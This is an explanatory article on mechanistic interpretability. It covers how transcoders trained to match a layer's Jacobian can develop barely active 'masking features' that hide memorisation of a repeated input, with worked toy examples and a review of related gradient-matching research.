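# Gradient masking in transcoders and sparse autoencoders

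## Transcoders, sparse autoencoders and their Jacobians

Gradient masking in transcoders is a training failure in which some hidden units supply large gradients while staying barely active. A transcoder is a sparse, learned replacement for one layer of a neural network. If it is also trained to match the layer's gradients, it can develop units with large weights and very negative biases, which help satisfy the training objective but add almost nothing to the output. Olah (2025) reported this in an informal note in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, based on work with a toy model and without measurements. The term comes from research on adversarial attacks, where it describes models that learn to manipulate their gradients.

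The problem arises in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. A stand-in for part of the network helps with this only if it works the way the original does, and comparing their gradients is one way to check.

### Layers, features and dictionaries

A typical transformer language model alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. In its simplest form, an MLP layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix to produce the output. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. The classic nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron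 is active when its value after the ReLU is above zero.

Most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to study individually. Researchers therefore train a second, much wider network in which only a small share of the units is active on any one input, hoping that each unit will represent one thing. Such a network is called a sparse dictionary, and its units are called features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, prefer the word "latents" because it has not yet been shown that the units correspond to features of the model itself.

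A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary that learns to reproduce a vector of activations from that same vector. Each feature i has an encoder wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder dᵢ. The encoder and the bias determine how active the feature is, and the decoder is the vector that the feature adds to the output, scaled by its activation aᵢ:

aᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

SAE(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) dᵢ + c

The vector c is a constant, the same for every input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, kept this architecture and changed the target. Their transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. The formula is the same,

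TC(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) dᵢ + c,

but training now minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ(x).

The squared error trains the transcoder to approximate the layer's output. The sum of the activations is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

Transcoders were attractive for circuit analysis, which traces how one feature brings about another. With SAEs on either side of an MLP layer, an early feature influences a late one through every neuron in between, and that influence changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the direct influence between two transcoder features is the early feature's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector.

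### L0 and L1

Researchers want to keep L0, the number of features active on an input, small. It can be very small compared with the size of the dictionary. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports an average L0 of 88 with ten million features on an 18-layer model, and 235 with thirty million features on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise L0, the number of active features. A tiny change to a weight almost never switches a feature on or off, so the derivative of L0 is zero nearly everywhere. L1, the sum of the activations, can serve as a trainable substitute because it changes smoothly, and lowering it pushes weak features to zero, which also lowers L0.

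The L1 penalty is an imperfect measure of sparsity. As Shi and colleagues point out, it favours smaller activations even when exactly the same features fire, so training shrinks activations even though this adds some error. The plain sum of activations also depends on how each feature is scaled. Halving a feature's encoder weights and bias while doubling its decoder leaves the output unchanged but halves that feature's penalty. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, describes the usual remedy, which is to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector. The L1 penalty is then Σᵢ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖, the total size of what the features add to the output.

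Weighting the L1 penalty by decoder length stops the autoencoder from lowering it by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors, but L1 still does not count active features. A feature with activation 0.01 and a decoder vector of length 1 adds 1 to L0 but only 0.01 to L1. Several newer designs stay closer to L0 by fixing the number of active features or using a penalty that levels off for large activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the standard L1 autoencoder now serves mainly as a baseline.

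### From representation to computation

Olah argues that researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changes when a transcoder replaces an SAE. An SAE models what a layer represents. Its features describe a vector, and the description is valid if the features are intelligible and add up to the vector, even if it is awkward to use for other purposes. A transcoder models what a layer computes, so its features amount to a claim about how the layer produces its output from its input, and that claim can be false even when every output is right.

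For example, suppose the original layer computes the absolute value of a single number, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the training data contain only the inputs −1, 0 and 1. A transcoder that computes ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(−2x − 1) matches the layer on all three inputs. Its features also have the same activations as the original solution's, so the error and the sparsity penalty are the same for both. But at x = 0.5 the layer gives 0.5 and the transcoder gives 0, and at x = 2 the layer gives 2 and the transcoder gives 3.

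Three data points are far too few, and Olah argues that real transcoders have less room to diverge from the original layer's computation because each one must predict the true output of a single layer, after a single nonlinearity. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. Transcoders can still diverge, as they did in Olah's toy model, where they learned features that memorise one repeated input which the original layer does not treat specially.

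In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compared an SAE with a transcoder on natural language, using a small model built for such tests. Its MLP layers have 8,192 neurons, of which exactly 8 are active at a time, so each output is a sparse sum of known vectors. They trained the SAE and the transcoder on one layer, with the same width and sparsity as the layer itself. The transcoder had a lower normalised squared error (0.01 against 0.038 for the SAE) and a higher average cosine similarity between a true output vector and the closest learned one (0.709 against 0.465).

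So the harder target seems to push a dictionary towards the real mechanism. But a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even though the transcoder had an error of one per cent and an architecture that could have copied the layer. Some of that shortfall may come from rarely active neurons, which count fully in the average cosine but barely affect the error. Even so, the transcoder reached a low error without closely matching the true vectors.

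Differences between transcoders and the original layers matter more when the transcoders replace those layers. A replacement model is the original model with some components swapped for sparse learned approximations. Ameisen and colleagues built one by replacing all the MLP layers of their 18-layer model with transcoders whose features can also write to later layers. Its most likely next token matched the original's on half of their test prompts. To study a single prompt, they also freeze the attention patterns and add the remaining errors back in, which makes the outputs match exactly. They warn that even then the two models may use different mechanisms.

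The missing property is mechanistic faithfulness, which means computing an output by the same mechanism as the original model, not only giving the same output. Ameisen and colleagues measure it by disturbing both models in the same way and comparing the effects. One layer after the disturbance, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues point out that for a single layer and its replacement, under very small disturbances, this means comparing their Jacobians.

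### The Jacobian of a transcoder

The Jacobian of a layer at an input x is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The entry in row r and column s is the rate at which output r changes as input s changes, so each row is the gradient of one output. These gradients describe how the layer responds to a small change in its input when its weights are fixed, whereas the gradients used in training are taken with respect to the weights.

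For a ReLU transcoder the Jacobian follows in a few lines. Add a small vector δ to the input x. The sum inside the ReLU, wᵢ · x + bᵢ, then changes by wᵢ · δ, and the bias drops out because it is a constant. If the sum was positive, the ReLU passes the change on in full. If it was negative, a small enough change leaves it negative and the activation stays at zero. (At exactly zero the derivative does not exist, a case that inputs almost never hit.) An active feature therefore changes the output by (wᵢ · δ) dᵢ, and an inactive one changes nothing. Adding up the active features gives

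J_TC(x) = Σ dᵢ wᵢᵀ, summed over the features active at x.

The term dᵢ wᵢᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row r and column s is the r-th number of dᵢ times the s-th number of wᵢ. Olah notes that the Jacobian of a ReLU MLP layer has the same form, with neurons in place of features. The formula also applies to an SAE, but an SAE is trained to reproduce its input, so its Jacobian carries no information about what the next layer computes.

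Neither the bias nor the size of the activation appears in the formula. The bias helps determine whether a feature is included in the sum, but each included feature contributes its full outer product whether its activation is 100 or 0.001.

An example transcoder has two inputs, two outputs, two features and c = 0, and its input is x = (2, 1). Feature 1 has w₁ = (1, 0), b₁ = −1 and d₁ = (3, 0), so its activation is 2 − 1 = 1. Feature 2 has w₂ = (1, 1) and d₂ = (0, 2), so w₂ · x = 2 + 1 = 3. Only b₂ varies.

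| b₂ | a₂ | Output | Jacobian (rows) | L0 | L1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | (3, 2) | (3, 0), (2, 2) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| −2.9 | 0.1 | (3, 0.2) | (3, 0), (2, 2) | 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| −3.1 | 0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0), (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Lowering b₂ from −2 to −2.9 removes nine tenths of what feature 2 adds to the output and to L1, but leaves the Jacobian unchanged. Lowering it further to −3.1 removes the feature's entire contribution to the Jacobian at once. Gradient masking exploits the range just before that drop, where a feature adds little to the output and L1 but still contributes fully to the Jacobian.

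The rank of a transcoder's Jacobian cannot exceed L0, as the last column of the table illustrates. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Every column of an outer product dᵢ wᵢᵀ is a multiple of dᵢ, so its rank is one, and a sum of k outer products has rank at most k. With b₂ at −3.1, only feature 1 is active, and the transcoder no longer responds to a small change in the second input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, consider this a basic handicap, since ordinary MLP layers respond to small changes in comparatively many directions. Their skip transcoder adds a linear term W_skip x to the output, which adds the matrix W_skip to the Jacobian at every input, so the rank is no longer limited to L0.

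How much the bound costs depends on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, express it as a ceiling on Jacobian agreement, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, each written out as one long vector, averaged over inputs. At a given input, the best that any matrix of rank L0 can reach is

√(σ₁² + … + σ_L0²) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of the layer's Jacobian, the strengths of its response along successive independent directions. If a layer responded equally strongly in 100 directions, a transcoder with 25 active features could reach at most √(25/100) = 0.5. A layer that responds mainly in a few directions leaves the ceiling much higher.

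Measured agreement in language models is low. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a value of about 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Features whose weights closely match a single neuron of the original layer gave that value on their own, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. Lindsey and colleagues found that agreement tended to get worse as transcoders grew larger. They got substantially higher agreement at the same L0 from a dictionary whose units each apply a whole matrix to the input, which allows the rank to exceed L0. This fits the idea that the rank bound is partly responsible for the low agreement, though such units also differ from transcoder features in other ways.

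## Why train a transcoder to match gradients

The usual transcoder loss combines output error with a sparsity penalty, and neither term depends directly on the transcoder's Jacobian. An obvious way to improve Jacobian agreement is to add a term that rewards it. Olah tried this on a toy layer whose mechanism is known exactly, but asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

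### A layer with a known mechanism

Olah's layer applies the absolute-value function from the earlier example to each input coordinate separately:

yⱼ = |xⱼ| = ReLU(xⱼ) + ReLU(−xⱼ)

Each coordinate has two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, and no neuron reads more than one coordinate. A faithful transcoder would have the same structure.

The inputs are sparse, with each coordinate having a fixed probability of being a random number between −1 and 1 and otherwise being zero. Olah trained the transcoder with a tanh penalty, which levels off for large activations. With ordinary L1, the transcoders used their extra capacity to learn duplicate features and were generally messier. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe how researchers had already tried the tanh penalty on SAEs because L1 shrinks strong activations.

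To see what the transcoder had learned, Olah recorded what each feature added to the output on many inputs. He then tried to explain each record as a combination of a few candidate features: ReLU(xⱼ) and ReLU(−xⱼ) for each coordinate, and a feature that memorises one input. In this first experiment, the learned features matched the ReLU candidates with only a small residual. So on data without repetition, the transcoder learned the true mechanism without being trained to match gradients.

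### How a repeated input leads to memorisation

Olah then made a fixed share of the inputs equal to one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). At a share of 5%, where memorisation was only just starting to appear, the transcoder learned a feature that adds

p · ReLU(s p · x − t)

to the output, where s is a scale and t a threshold. This feature detects p and produces p. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The transcoder still had features for each of the first three coordinates, but their encoders had rotated so that they stayed inactive at p.

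A small example with hand-picked weights shows how such a transcoder can fit most of its data. The transcoder has three non-negative inputs. Its datapoint feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), with decoder (1, 1, 1). Its feature for the first coordinate is ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), with decoder (1, 0, 0), and the features for the other two coordinates follow the same pattern.

| Input | Output of the layer | Output of the transcoder |
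|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The transcoder is exactly right at p and on every input with a single non-zero coordinate. It is wrong when two or three coordinates are non-zero in some other combination, which rarely happens if the inputs are sparse enough.

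The sparsity penalty favours this solution. At p, the faithful transcoder needs three active features, each adding a vector of length 1, so its L0 and L1 are both 3. The memorising transcoder needs only one, which adds a vector of length √3, so its L0 is 1 and its L1 is about 1.73.

Olah names two necessary conditions for datapoint features that the original layer does not have itself: the transcoder's training data must repeat a point, and training must penalise activity. To find out how the two interact, he varied both and measured memorisation. If a feature adds the vector c to the output at p, its memorisation score is

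ReLU(c · p/‖p‖ − max(c₁, c₂, c₃)),

and the score of the transcoder is the sum over its features. A faithful feature with c = (1, 0, 0, …) scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative. A datapoint feature with c = p scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. Olah describes the measure as crude. The scan showed that the product of the repetition rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty governs whether datapoint features form.

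A rough estimate of how memorising p changes the loss suggests why the product matters. Each time p appears, memorising it lowers the penalty by an amount proportional to λ, the weight of the sparsity term. Averaged over the training data, this reduction is proportional to λ times the share of inputs that equal p. The main drawback is extra error on other inputs, which depends much less on λ or the share. Memorisation lowers the total loss once the product is large enough to outweigh that error, so a high value of either λ or the share can make up for a low value of the other.

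Datapoint features are not always a fault, because a language model probably memorises some texts, and a transcoder that replaces one of its layers should then contain matching features. But the absolute-value layer computes nothing special at p, so in this example only the transcoder has memorised p.

Toy models had shown similar behaviour before. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) found that small networks that overfitted limited datasets stored individual data points instead of general features. Adam Jermyn extended the work with repeated data and found both kinds of feature in the same network, according to a discussion of the paper on LessWrong. In Olah's experiments, by contrast, the network under study is correct and its replacement memorises.

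This result casts doubt on an argument in *Sparse Transformer*, the study in which a transcoder outperformed an SAE on natural language. The paper argues that the transcoder did better because it had to reproduce the layer's behaviour across the input distribution, which rules out convenient but unfaithful solutions. Olah's transcoder had to meet the same requirement, but it still learned such a solution when the data contained a repeated point.

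### The Jacobian at the repeated point

The faithful and the memorising transcoder give the same output at p but have different Jacobians there. In the faithful transcoder, three features are active at p, and each contributes a matrix with a single 1 on the diagonal. In the memorising transcoder, only the datapoint feature is active, and its contribution s p pᵀ puts the value s in all nine positions. For s = 1, the parts of the two Jacobians that concern the first three coordinates are

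| Transcoder | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Memorising | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

(The remaining coordinates of p are zero, where the absolute value has no derivative. Common machine-learning software sets the derivative of the ReLU there to zero, which makes their entries zero.)

An off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian measures how much one output responds to a different input. In the original layer, the second output does not depend on the first input. In the memorising transcoder, all three outputs fall to 0.9 when x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9 (third row of the earlier table), so the second output wrongly depends on the first input. We can detect this false dependence from the Jacobian at p, but not from the output at p.

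Comparing weights is an awkward way to look for the difference. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight matrices but not its function, and so does doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. Neither change affects the Jacobian, which is a sum over active units of the outer product of each unit's output and input weights. The rescaling cancels within each product, and the order of the units doesn't affect the sum. Olah therefore regards the Jacobian, as a function of the input, as a natural standard form of a ReLU layer's parameters. Unlike the weights alone, it also reflects which units are active together on real data.

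### The Jacobian matching loss

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. With S(x) for the sparsity penalty and μ for the weight of the new term, the transcoder minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ S(x) + μ ‖J_MLP(x) − J_TC(x)‖²_F,

averaged over the training inputs. The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix.

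In the example, the two matrices differ by 1 in six positions, so the Jacobian term at p is 6μ. Another value of s can lower this, but not below 2μ, because no rank-one matrix can get closer to a matrix whose three singular values are all 1. If the sparsity penalty is L1, memorising p reduces it by at most (3 − √3)λ, or about 1.27λ. Memorisation therefore increases the total loss at p when μ is above about 0.63λ. This threshold doesn't depend on how often p is repeated, because the reduction and the Jacobian term both apply each time p appears.

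This calculation assumes that only the datapoint feature is active at p. If other features were barely active there, they could correct the Jacobian while adding little to L1, which makes gradient masking possible.

For a real layer, the full Jacobian is too expensive to compute at every training step. If a layer has 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the matrix has 16 million entries for every token. Olah's substitute is to multiply both Jacobians by a random vector v and compare the results:

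K ‖J_MLP(x) v − J_TC(x) v‖²

The vector J(x)v is the rate at which the output changes when the input moves in the direction v, so the estimate uses one random direction at a time. The constant K depends on how v is drawn. If v is a random unit vector in n dimensions, K = n.

To see that the estimate is right on average, write A for the difference between the Jacobians. Because v has no preferred direction and length 1, the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix divided by n. Then

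E[n ‖Av‖²] = n E[vᵀAᵀA v] = n tr(AᵀA E[vvᵀ])
= tr(AᵀA) = ‖A‖²_F.

Here E denotes the average over v, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

A single estimate can be far off. In the three-dimensional example, the true value is 6, but a vector v along p gives 12 and one perpendicular to p gives 3. Training can tolerate this noise because it averages over many inputs and steps. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) tests a similar estimate, used to keep the Jacobian of an image classifier small. The estimate's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of random vectors, but with batches of 100 images, one vector per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without the Jacobian term, and about twice as long in the worst case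 observed.

Hoffman and colleagues multiplied the Jacobian by a random vector on the output side, while Olah multiplies on the input side. Both choices give the same average because transposing a matrix does not change its Frobenius norm. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives algorithms for both. For a ReLU transcoder, the input-side product is Σ (wᵢ · v) dᵢ over the active features, which needs only one dot product per feature.

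In Olah's experiment with the repeated point p, adding the Jacobian term removed the datapoint feature and greatly lowered the memorisation score, but the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated. A small rotation could survive because it lowers the total loss, as long as the sparsity penalty still rises with activation. If the encoder of the first feature tilts from (1, 0, 0) to (1, −θ, −θ), its activation at p falls by 2θ. The sparsity penalty then falls roughly in proportion to θ, while the output error and the Jacobian term grow only with θ², so for small enough θ the decrease outweighs the increase.

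The score is good evidence that the datapoint feature went away. It provides little evidence about gradient masking, because it measures what each feature adds to the output at p, and a barely active feature adds almost nothing there.

Jacobian matching also compares one layer with its replacement, so it does not directly address errors that arise across several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows such an error in a toy model of Boolean logic. Transcoders whose features can write to later layers replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits that produced the right behaviour through a different computation.

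### Earlier uses of gradient matching

The technique is older than transcoders. In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) trained networks to match both the values and the derivatives of a target function. They too used random unit vectors to avoid computing full Jacobians. The term "Sobolev training" comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions takes their derivatives into account.

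Derivatives carry extra information about the target. For example, one point and the slope determine a straight line, just as two points do. Czarnecki and colleagues tested derivative matching on seven standard test functions and found much lower test error on six. On the seventh, a very bumpy function, the method did worse when training data were scarce. They also compressed networks that play the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders into smaller ones, and the smaller networks imitated the originals more closely when training included derivatives.

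Two of their theoretical results bear on whether a transcoder's gradients can be unrelated to its behaviour. The first is that for any values and gradients specified at a finite set of inputs, some ReLU network has exactly those values and gradients, even if the two are unrelated. In one dimension, the proof places a small bump at each input. Each bump is a straight segment with the required value and slope near the input, and returns to zero on either side. The second result is that a smooth function cannot come arbitrarily close to a target throughout a region while its derivatives come arbitrarily close to something other than the target's derivatives. So gradients can be unrelated to behaviour only where the training data leave gaps, and these gaps are enormous in the thousands of dimensions of a language model's activations.

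Neither result settles what training will find. The first shows that some network exists if there is no sparsity penalty or size limit, but transcoders have both. Still, the first result means that a perfect gradient match on the training inputs cannot by itself prove that two networks behave alike between those inputs.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, gave a more intuitive account of what the loss does. Their setting was distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Suppose training adds a small random vector ξ to every input, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The average squared difference between teacher T and student S is then approximately

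‖T(x) − S(x)‖² + σ² ‖J_T(x) − J_S(x)‖²_F.

Matching Jacobians therefore amounts to matching outputs at slightly disturbed inputs. In the toy example, disturbing p produces inputs such as (0.9, 1, 1), where the memorising transcoder gives the wrong answer. For ReLU networks, however, the formula requires a disturbance too small to switch any unit on or off. Even a tiny disturbance can switch off a barely active feature, so the two methods can give quite different results for such features.

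Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to train better students, while Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023) had a purpose closer to Olah's. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, they asked whether the student comes to rely on the same cues as the teacher. They built images that combined a photograph, a picture of clothing and a patch of random pixels, and made some or all of these cues predict the correct label. They then trained the teacher and student on data with different combinations of predictive cues.

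On these images, Jacobian matching had a subtle effect. It mostly made students less likely to pick up cues that only their own training data contained. It brought the outputs of student and teacher closer when both had trained on the same kind of data, but moved them further apart when the data differed. Results were clearer on a synthetic task that offered an easy cue alongside a harder rule. Students whose teacher used the harder rule learned it in fewer steps with Jacobian matching, though they never learned it if the easy cue was present in every example. Wu and colleagues conclude that mechanisms transfer imperfectly.

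Wu and colleagues also use a weaker definition of a mechanism than the one that matters for transcoders. They count two networks as sharing a mechanism if changing the same cues leaves their predictions unchanged, whatever happens inside the networks. Even by this standard, matching gradients helped only partly. But a transcoder copies only one layer, so these distillation results may understate how much gradient matching can help transcoders.

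### Why an exact match is not the goal

Olah argues that a transcoder should probably not match the original Jacobian perfectly. The reason is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features. When one feature is active, its neurons also respond to changes in the other features they help represent. Those responses appear in the Jacobian, although they play no part in how the layer processes the current input.

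Olah gives the example of a feature spread over ten neurons. When only that feature is active, he expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value, which corresponds to the feature, and nine small ones, which correspond to other things the ten neurons help represent. The small ones are artefacts of how the layer stores its features, and he thinks researchers should not care about modelling them.

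A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose that each of the ten neurons serves the shared feature and one other feature of its own, with equal weight. Each neuron's input weights are then f + fₖ and its output weights g + gₖ, where f and g belong to the shared feature, fₖ and gₖ belong to the other one, and all the input directions are perpendicular unit vectors, as are all the output directions. The Jacobian with all ten neurons active is

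J = Σₖ (g + gₖ)(f + fₖ)ᵀ.

Its singular values are the eigenvalues of a ten-by-ten matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. One is 11 and the other nine are 1.

A transcoder that represents only the shared feature would have a Jacobian proportional to g fᵀ. Its cosine similarity with J is 10/√130, or about 0.88, even though it describes the active feature perfectly. Shifting the feature's weights towards the ten irrelevant features raises the similarity to 11/√130, or about 0.96. In this example, then, training for higher similarity makes the feature less clean.

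It is unclear how often language models are in this situation. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe one possible case. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate. Each also responds to unrelated things, so no single neuron stands for the colour. Some transcoder features in that layer combine two to four neurons and respond to red specifically. However, in the later layers of the models they studied, features that closely match a single neuron often account for around half or more of all feature activations, and the ten-neuron picture does not describe those features well. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure how far the model itself represents the cleaner features that transcoders find by combining neurons.

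If the picture does hold, the Jacobian term conflicts with sparsity. The rank of a transcoder's Jacobian cannot exceed its L0, so matching all ten singular values in the example requires at least ten active features, even though one would be enough to describe the computation. An L0 penalty would count all nine extra features in full, whereas an L1 penalty is very small for features that are barely active.

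## How a nearly inactive feature can supply a large gradient

A transcoder can satisfy part of the Jacobian term with features that add almost nothing to its output. Olah writes that transcoders can create these "masking features", as we can call them, by combining large weights with very negative biases. The weights give the features large gradients, and the biases keep them barely active, so they add little to the L1 penalty. Olah attributes this trick to the difference between L1 and L0, and says that the tanh penalty helps significantly because it is closer to L0. He adds that if the trick turned out to be a problem, training could also penalise the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

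Olah writes in the note that he observed the trick, but he gives no measurements of it and no example with its weights. He doesn't say how many masking features appeared, how much of the Jacobian they supplied, or which experiment produced them, so the trick could have appeared in one run or in most of them. He also gives no comparison for his remark about the tanh penalty.

Olah also does not say whether masking features ever allowed a datapoint feature to survive Jacobian matching, which would be the most worrying outcome for interpretability. In the one Jacobian matching experiment shown in the note, the datapoint feature disappeared.

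Published results on language models do not fill this gap. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed how much individual features contributed to the Jacobian in Gemma 3 4B, which a search for masking features would need. But they grouped the features by how closely they resembled neurons, not by how active they were, so their results do not show whether barely active features contributed much.

### Scaling one feature

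Suppose a feature with encoder w, bias b and decoder d has a positive activation a at an input p. It adds a vector of length a‖d‖ to the output and adds a‖d‖ to the decoder-weighted L1 penalty. Its contribution to the Jacobian has norm ‖w‖‖d‖, regardless of the size of a.

To lengthen the encoder while keeping the activation small, choose a unit vector u, a scale s and a small target activation ε, and set

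w = s u and b = ε − s (u · p).

At p, the sum inside the ReLU is then s (u · p) + ε − s (u · p) = ε for any s. The table shows the result for ε = 0.01, u · p = 1 and a decoder of length 1.

| s | Bias | Added to output and L1 | Norm added to Jacobian | Distance from p to where the feature switches off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | −9.99 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 100 | −99.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 |

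Raising s makes the gradient as large as we like, and the output and L1 do not change. The price is in the last column. Moving away from p against the direction u lowers the activation by s for every unit of distance, so the feature switches off after a distance of ε/s. For any active ReLU feature, the size of its output contribution equals the size of its Jacobian contribution times its distance from this switching-off point:

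a‖d‖ = ‖w‖‖d‖ × a/‖w‖.

A feature can therefore combine a large gradient with a small output only at inputs that barely switch it on.

The phrase "large weights" is ambiguous because rescaling a feature can lengthen its encoder without changing what the transcoder computes. Anthropic rescales trained dictionaries so that every decoder has length 1. The activation is then the size of the feature's contribution to the output, and the length of the encoder is the size of its contribution to the Jacobian. Under this scaling, a masking feature has a very long encoder compared with its activation.

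The very negative bias keeps the feature inactive on other inputs. Flipping the signs of both w and d leaves the matrix d wᵀ unchanged, so a feature with encoder −w, decoder −d and a suitable bias would supply the same gradient at p. But for s = 100, that bias would be 100.01, so the feature would have an activation of 100.01 when the input is zero, where the version with the negative bias is off.

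Some transcoders use a JumpReLU instead of a ReLU. A JumpReLU outputs its input if the input exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. An active feature therefore cannot have an activation below the threshold, but it can still add little to the output and much more to the Jacobian if its decoder vector is short and its encoder vector is long. For example, with a threshold of 0.1, an encoder vector of length 100 and a decoder vector of length 0.01, a feature just above the threshold adds a vector of length about 0.001 to the output and a matrix of norm 1 to the Jacobian.

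### A masked Jacobian in three coordinates

The earlier example with p = (1, 1, 1) shows how masking features could hide memorisation. The layer's Jacobian there is the identity matrix, and the memorising transcoder has the datapoint feature

(1, 1, 1) · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2),

whose Jacobian at p has a 1 in all nine positions, a squared error of 6. Assume that the ordinary features are off at p, as they were in Olah's trained transcoder.

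Now add three masking features with hand-picked weights:

(−1, 0, 0) · ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 2 + ε)

(0, −1, 0) · ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 2 + ε)

(0, 0, −1) · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2 + ε)

At p, each of the three features has activation ε. The first feature subtracts 1 from the second and third entries in row 1 of the Jacobian. These entries are the false dependences of the first output on the other two coordinates. The other two features do the same for rows 2 and 3.

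| Row of the Jacobian at p | Datapoint feature | Masking features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, −1, −1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

The total is the identity matrix, so the squared Jacobian error falls from 6 to 0. Each output becomes 1 − ε instead of 1, so with ε = 0.01 the squared output error is only 0.0003. The datapoint feature still has an activation of 1 and still produces the whole output at p. If we looked only at the Jacobian, we would conclude that the transcoder handles the three coordinates separately.

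Raising the bias of the datapoint feature from −2 to −2 + ε removes even the small output error, because it raises the feature's activation to 1 + ε, which makes up for what the masking features subtract. The transcoder then matches both the output and the Jacobian exactly at p. This is a simple case of Czarnecki and colleagues' result that, for any choice of values and gradients at a finite set of inputs, some ReLU network fits them.

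The correction needs at least three masking features, because the difference between the identity matrix and the all-ones matrix has rank three and each feature contributes a matrix of rank one. These extra features raise L0, and how much they increase the loss depends on the sparsity penalty.

None of the weights in this example are large. The encoders have length √2 because the entries that need correcting have size 1. Each masking feature adds 0.01 to the output and a matrix of norm 1.41 to the Jacobian, a ratio of 141, compared with 1.7 for the datapoint feature. If the original layer had larger gradients, the masking features might need larger weights.

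The masking features do almost nothing on the rest of the data. An input with a single non-zero coordinate activates none of the three. When both of a masking feature's input coordinates are random numbers between 0 and 1, the feature activates only if their sum exceeds 2 − ε. This happens with probability ε²/2, or once in 20,000 cases for ε = 0.01. Even then, the activation is at most ε, because no coordinate exceeds 1.

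That last property depends on p being at a corner of the input range. If the repeated point were (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the first masking feature would become (−1, 0, 0) · ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1 + ε). At the input (0, 1, 1) its activation would be 1 + ε, and it would wrongly subtract about 1 from the first output. A ReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of its boundary, and its activation grows with distance from it. Masking therefore adds the least error on other inputs when few of them lie further along the encoder's direction than the repeated point.

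### Would training find such a solution?

The example shows that a low-loss solution exists, but not that gradient descent would reach it. At p, the output error and the sparsity penalty both fall as ε gets smaller, but when ε reaches zero, the masking features switch off and the squared Jacobian error jumps from 0 back to 6. So no value of ε is best, since a smaller positive value always gives a lower loss.

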